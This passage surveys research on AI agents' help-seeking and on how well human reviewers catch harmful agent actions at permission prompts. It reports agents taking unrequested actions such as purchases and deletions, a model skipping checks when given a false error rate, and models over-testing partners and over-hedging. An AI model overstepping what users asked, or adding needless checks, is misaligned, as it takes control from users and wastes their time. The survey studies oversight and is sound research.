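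The reviewer usually acted on the error rate it was given, even when that rate was false. In another test, 30% of the drafts were wrong but the reviewer was told 3%. It checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it was told the true rate, none did. The false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes through missed errors. Warning the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified didn't help much. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, it described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

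Claude was acting on costs stated in its prompt, and the experiment tested only one model. Still, the result shows that a model can adjust its checking to a partner's stated reliability. An agent told that its human reviewer was 99% accurate might rely on that figure just as readily.

### Does an unreliable helper get fewer questions?

Under the basic rule, an agent should ask less often as the human becomes less reliable. Few studies vary only the human's reliability. Pochampally's matched scenarios, for example, vary the stakes and reversibility but not how often the user is right.

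The most direct test is in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*. Seven open models could answer a multiple-choice question or consult an expert, and the prompt stated the expert's accuracy. When consulting was free, a model should have asked whenever its own chance of error was higher than the expert's. Raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% lowers that threshold from a 40% chance of error to 5%. Given the models' measured confidence, this should have increased the share of questions on which they asked by 42 to 72 percentage points.

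The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. Four of the seven models asked the better expert slightly less often. How often the models asked depended on their own confidence but hardly at all on the expert's accuracy.

In a separate exercise without exam questions, six of the seven models repeated the expert's accuracy correctly every time. But when they had to combine it with their own accuracy and the cost of asking, they chose the better option only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, compared with 50% for always asking. When the prompt gave the expected score of each option, they chose the better one 83.4% to 99.7% of the time.

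But developers can't simply add those scores to every prompt, because a table of expected scores made three of the models' own answers to science questions less accurate, by 5.6 to 35.6 points in one version of the test. Training the models to choose better reduced their losses by 59% to 87%, but it also made them more likely to change their choice when the expert's accuracy and the penalty for asking changed by equal amounts, which should not have affected the decision.

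The seven models have at most 32 billion parameters and ran with reasoning turned off. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that reasoning helped models use stated costs, so it might also help them use a helper's stated accuracy. The study also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol with experts who were 80% and 95% accurate, but on different sets of questions, so the effect of the expert can't be separated from the effect of the questions. The prompts also didn't say that the expert was human.

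### Learning how reliable a partner is

Real agents are seldom told how often a person is right, so they have to work it out from experience. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested this with 324 scenarios involving imperfect partners, such as advisers who recommend shipping routes. Because the rules and costs of each scenario are fully specified, the researchers could calculate the best decision at every step.

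They also wrote 36 pairs of histories that differed mainly in the evidence about the partner. In 31 pairs, this difference should have changed the decision. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice for both histories in all 36 pairs, and the other six models did so in 81% to 97% of pairs. So these models adjust to a partner's record, at least when the scenario states what that record implies.

Some agents were too cautious overall. In one scenario, the best choice was to keep a basic contract after the partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. Both were right to choose more protection after a failure than after a success, but they bought too much in both cases.

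The same two models also tested their partners too often. Of 32 scenarios where testing wasn't worthwhile, Gemini tested in 26 and Sonnet in 29. In one of them, the test cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by only 0.046. In 17 of the 32, no available test could have improved a later decision, yet Sonnet still tested in 15. An agent with this habit would probably ask people questions whose answers couldn't change what it does.

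An agent can sometimes learn more about an adviser by relying on that adviser alone. In one route-planning scenario, following one adviser's route has an expected cost of 1.860 in the first round, while reserving two advisers' routes has an expected cost of 1.837. Following one adviser shows whether that person was right, whereas reserving both routes shows only that at least one adviser was. Over three rounds, the expected cost is 8.681 if the agent starts by following one adviser and 9.282 if it starts by reserving both routes. In 15 scenarios, the benefit of learning outweighed an immediate saving. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the option that reveals more in all 15, Sonnet in one and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none.

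These results suggest that stronger models can respond to a partner's reliability. But most of the decisions were about delegating, testing or hedging, so the results don't show that an agent would ask a real user fewer questions if that user often answered wrongly.

Other studies test only part of the prediction. In *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025), models usually placed more trust in people described as competent, for example by offering them larger loans. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), an adviser's stated accuracy affected how much a model's confidence changed, but the model gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its answer. Neither study measured whether models asked unreliable people less often.

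Even agents that calculate the value of a question may assume an attentive user. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a simulated user gave replies like "Just go with your best guess" a fifth of the time, but the agent's model of the user didn't allow for them. If the other replies are all correct and the burden of a question is a tenth of the stakes, the asking threshold should rise from 0.10 to 0.10/0.8, or 0.125. The agent was still accurate compared with other methods, perhaps because such a small change affects few decisions.

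### Making the decision outside the model

Software around the model can make the comparison instead. In a second task from the help-seeking study, eight models could consult another AI that was right 64% of the time, and a right answer was worth 1 point. A simple external rule that compared the expected scores of answering and asking earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices.

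Using each model's average accuracy worked as well as using its confidence on each question, probably because the stated confidence carried little information. One of the eight models, Gemma 4 E4B, effectively reported the same confidence every time. An agent that knows only its average accuracy can't identify which of its decisions are hard, but it can still avoid asking when asking clearly isn't worth it.

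Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a separate model to predict when a content moderation system would be wrong, using signals such as the probabilities the system assigned to each label. This gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than any single signal. However, their cost formula adds the cost of an error that gets through and also subtracts the same amount when a human catches one, so it counts the benefit of catching an error twice. They set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of a mistake. With a perfect reviewer, the system would escalate when the chance of error exceeded 0.64 under the basic rule, but 0.32 under their formula.

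An external system can also learn from how useful its helper has been. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes image classifiers that learn during training how often to hand cases to a human, based on the human's competence and the penalty for each handover.

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule, under which the agent asks for help when help is likely enough to improve its output. The agent also asks occasionally when help seems unnecessary, because otherwise the system couldn't learn which cases it was missing. In tests on medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and math, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked far less often with the learned rule than by itself, and missed a similar or smaller share of the cases where help would have made a difference.

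An agent following that rule can still ask an unreliable person too often. For questions with a checkable answer, the rule counts help as useful when it turns a wrong answer into a right one, but doesn't subtract the cases where help turns a right answer into a wrong one. If the agent has error rate e, the human has error rate h, and their errors are independent, the chance of a correction is e(1 − h), but the net gain in accuracy is e − h. When both error rates are 10%, the chance of a correction is 9% and the net gain is zero.

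The system is also designed to ask for help in a fixed share of the cases where help would work, such as 90%. If the human is equally reliable on every case, the same asking policy meets this target whether they are right 95% or 60% of the time. The agent would therefore ask just as often if the human's answers got worse, unless its developer also set a limit based on how much the questions improved its overall accuracy.

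## Do the people who are asked behave as the models assume?

The rules for an approval gate depend on the reviewer's catch rate (d) and false rejection rate (f). The 13.6% catch rate used in earlier examples comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment and answer permission prompts. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 rejected the command, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands.

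With this many people, chance could move the figure by only about 2 points either way. It is less clear how well the result applies to real work. Developers guarding their own projects have more reason to look than the testers, who had nothing of their own to lose, and they also know which folders matter. But many real mistakes look more routine than the planted command did. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was replacing permission prompts by default.

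Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result doesn't show whether one tester in seven reads every prompt or every tester reads about one prompt in seven. If a few people read everything, a company could find them and send them the important questions, but it would have to change the prompts if everyone reads only some of them.

The catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is close to the drop over 50 questions in the earlier example of a tiring reviewer, but fatigue may not be the only cause. Suppose a tester starts with no idea how often prompts are dangerous. Under a standard rule, the chance that the next prompt is dangerous is 1/(n + 2) after n harmless ones, which is 14% after five prompts and 2% after fifty. If reading is worth the effort only when that chance is above 8%, the tester stops reading after 11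 harmless prompts, however alert they are. Also, if the command's timing was not random, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence, because people who choose manual approval may do different work.

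### What does a 97% approval rate show?

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. That looks like rubber-stamping, but if 97% of the agent's proposals are right, a perfect reviewer also approves 97%. The approval rate is

(1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − d),

and very different reviewers can produce the same value.

| Reviewer | Proposals that are wrong (e) | Catch rate (d) | False rejection rate (f) | Approval rate |
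|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| Rejects at random | 3% | 3% | 3% | 97% |
| Catches as much as the paid testers | 3% | 13.6% | 2.7% | 97% |
| Never rejects a right proposal | 10% | 30% | 0% | 97% |

The approval rate limits the share of mistakes a person can catch. Someone who rejects three proposals in a hundred can't catch more than three mistakes, so if ten proposals were wrong, they caught at most 30%. A company can calculate this maximum only if it knows how often the agent is wrong. An earlier article by Anthropic gave the approval rate as 93%, so rejections have fallen from 7% to 3%. This may be because the agent improved or because users stopped reading the proposals.

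The 97% also leaves out prompts that users have turned off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. If mistakes are equally common in all sessions, and people catch 13.6% of them when prompts are on, they catch about 10% overall.

Hospitals have the same problem interpreting doctors' responses to software that warns about prescriptions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. The share of overrides that expert reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. In one of these studies, by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode 77% of drug allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney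 function. The experts agreed with 92% of the allergy overrides but only 12% of the kidney ones. Five of the 23 studies looked at harm to patients, and all five found more harm after inappropriate overrides.

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which proposals are wrong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends giving reviewers materially incorrect proposals and blocking those proposals before they take effect. A few such tests are enough to spot a serious problem. Suppose each reviewer gets ten planted errors and has to catch at least five. Someone who catches 80% of errors would fail less than 1% of the time, and someone who catches 13.6% would pass less than 1% of the time.

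Asking reviewers how careful they are is a poor substitute for observing what they do. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that care in reviewing code doesn't imply care in approving actions. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approve at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers.

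### Why do users reject plans more often than prompts?

Several things may explain why Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Plans come up less often and may be easier to understand. A bad plan can also waste hours of the user's time, and users may want something different from what the agent proposes.

Being asked fewer questions can't by itself explain much of the gap. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers rejected only 17% of clearly dangerous commands. At that rate, people would reject only 17% of plans even if every plan were dangerous.

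Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, also found no benefit from asking less. In this experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying travel insurance, went beyond what the user had requested. People who were asked about all 18 actions blocked 60% of these overreaches. When an AI model approved eight harmless actions and left people with ten decisions, including all seven overreaches, they blocked 54%. But 18 questions may be too few to tire anyone.

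Clearer prompt content makes a bigger difference. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe actions. In one example, an agent asks to send an approved auditor a file containing raw invoice data that the user had said not to share. Four groups of 20 saw different prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions caught | Safe actions rejected | Median time |
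|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The advantage of the last prompt over the full log could be due to chance.

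Better prompts also take longer to read, so they are most useful at high stakes. In the earlier gate example, the chance of error is 5% and the benefit is 10. Suppose the burden of a question is 1 with the short description and grows with reading time. At L = 100, asking is worth about 5.0 with the short description and 4.9 with the consequence prompt. At L = 300, it is worth −0.5 and 2.5, so an agent should ask if it can use the consequence prompt and refrain if it is limited to short descriptions.

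Differences in clarity still can't explain most of the gap between plans and prompts. If 3% of proposals were wrong, replacing the short description with the consequence prompt would raise the share that people reject from 9% to 16%, which is much less than an increase from 3% to 39%.

The best explanation is probably the one suggested earlier, that a plan gives users a chance to say they wanted something else. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned risky commands.

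Higher stakes may add to the difference, because a bad plan wastes the user's own time. But most testers approved a dangerous command, which can do far more damage than a bad plan. Researchers could separate the explanations by planting the same mistake in a plan and in a permission prompt and comparing how many people catch it.

### From approving actions to watching the agent

People who have used Claude Code for 750 sessions use full automatic approval about twice as often as newcomers. They also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

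Experienced users may also differ from new users in ways other than experience. The study followed users who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Manual approval was the default at that time, so some of the change may also reflect people finding the setting that suited them.

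More interruptions per turn don't necessarily mean that users are watching more closely, either, because an agent that doesn't stop for approval can do more in a turn. If the agent took about 5 actions per prompt for new users and 12 for experienced ones, as it did for novices and experts in Anthropic's later study, interruptions would have fallen from about 1 per hundred actions to 0.75.

People interrupt for many reasons besides catching a mistake. In 32% of cases they stopped Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction, in 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help.

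Someone who supervises by interrupting also has to notice that something is wrong. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues mentioned earlier, each of the 36 participants completed six programming tasks. In two, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but had a hidden defect, and in another two, it visibly failed the checks. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 hidden-defect tasks. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

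They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The difference doesn't prove that looking longer helped, because repairing a defect also takes time.

A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that immediately followed a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

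The effect of feedback may last longer. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could also have helped. Someone supervising an agent at work may not learn about a missed defect for weeks, if ever.

### Repeated alerts and rare errors

Research on clinical reminders helps separate the effect of too many questions from that of familiarity. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analyzed more than 1.2 million reminders, such as those for overdue vaccinations, sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for every 5-percentage-point increase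 in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. Clinicians therefore seem to have reacted to how many reminders arrived at once and how many contained nothing new, rather than gradually paying less attention. A coding agent that keeps asking about the same harmless command could start by dropping those repeated questions.

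If the 30% drop is causal, the total number of reminders accepted would peak at about three per visit, and six would lead to 31% fewer acceptances than three. But the study compared clinicians with one another instead of changing how many reminders they received, and accepting a reminder isn't always the right decision. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a similar pattern in partly self-reported data from British nurses. Those who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than those who received fewer than 10.

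Other research varies how often there is something to find. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a mock baggage-screening experiment in which people missed targets four times as often when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers are all susceptible to this effect. Radiologists reading screening mammograms find cancer in only three or four of every thousand women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

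The rarity of unsafe actions may explain much of the difference between the experiments on agents. Half of the actions in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, as were 39% in Yan's if every overreach counts as unsafe. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 prompts. People in Hossain and colleagues' study missed 24% of unsafe actions even with the best prompt. If rarity multiplied that by four, they would miss nearly all of them. This is only a rough indication, because reading a prompt is a different task from searching an image, but a catch rate measured when half the actions are unsafe is probably far higher than the rate in ordinary work.

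Some of the effect may come from people wanting more evidence before they report a target, which Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) call a criterion shift in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. The shift lowers both the catch rate and the false rejection rate. It can be sensible when almost every proposal is right, because a strict reviewer would then mostly stop good actions. It becomes a mistake when the rare errors are serious enough to outweigh the benefits lost by stopping those actions.

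The rarity effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that were tried, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection of the rare ones, but the bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images with known answers did no better than having two people screen each image. Planted errors may therefore be more useful for measuring a reviewer's catch rate than for raising it.

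People don't always miss rare targets more often, though. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such increase, even among novices, perhaps because its targets were easy to see. Anthropic's planted command was also clearly dangerous, yet 86% of testers approved it. Many of them probably hadn't read the prompt, which is a different problem from looking at an image and missing the target.

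### Do people check more when more is at stake?

If people looked harder at dangerous actions, their average catch rate would understate how much they help with those actions. The experiments on AI advice described earlier gave conflicting results on whether people are more careful when the stakes are higher. In a visual search experiment, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that giving unequal rewards for different targets helped people detect the rare ones, but how often a target appeared still had a stronger effect than its reward. A reviewer told that a rare mistake would be very harmful may therefore look harder, but not hard enough to make up for its rarity.

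Developers say they adjust to risk. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6% said they more carefully check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. Wu and colleagues found that 21% of developers often let an agent read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet or other outside services.

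However, developers with more at stake in their work don't report being more careful. The 65 developers in Wu and colleagues' sample who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of seven kinds of action. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents.

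These developers may face more prompts or more time pressure. The survey method could also produce the pattern, because a respondent who ticks many boxes and gives high ratings throughout would appear both well informed and careless.

Yan recorded what people did instead of what they said, and found little sign that they were stricter about more consequential actions. Of the 34 people whose approval was required for every action, 12 approved a $12 insurance purchase. The same number approved each of three other actions: permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading their bank transactions, and reading their private messages. Only 7 approved a public post announcing that they were traveling, while 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Some may have welcomed the call, so approving it wasn't necessarily an error.

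Before the simulated day began, another group in Yan's experiment wrote rules for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They could always allow an action, never allow it, or have the assistant ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which suggests that they wanted to judge such actions themselves. But when the assistant asked about an overreach, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the people who had to approve every action.
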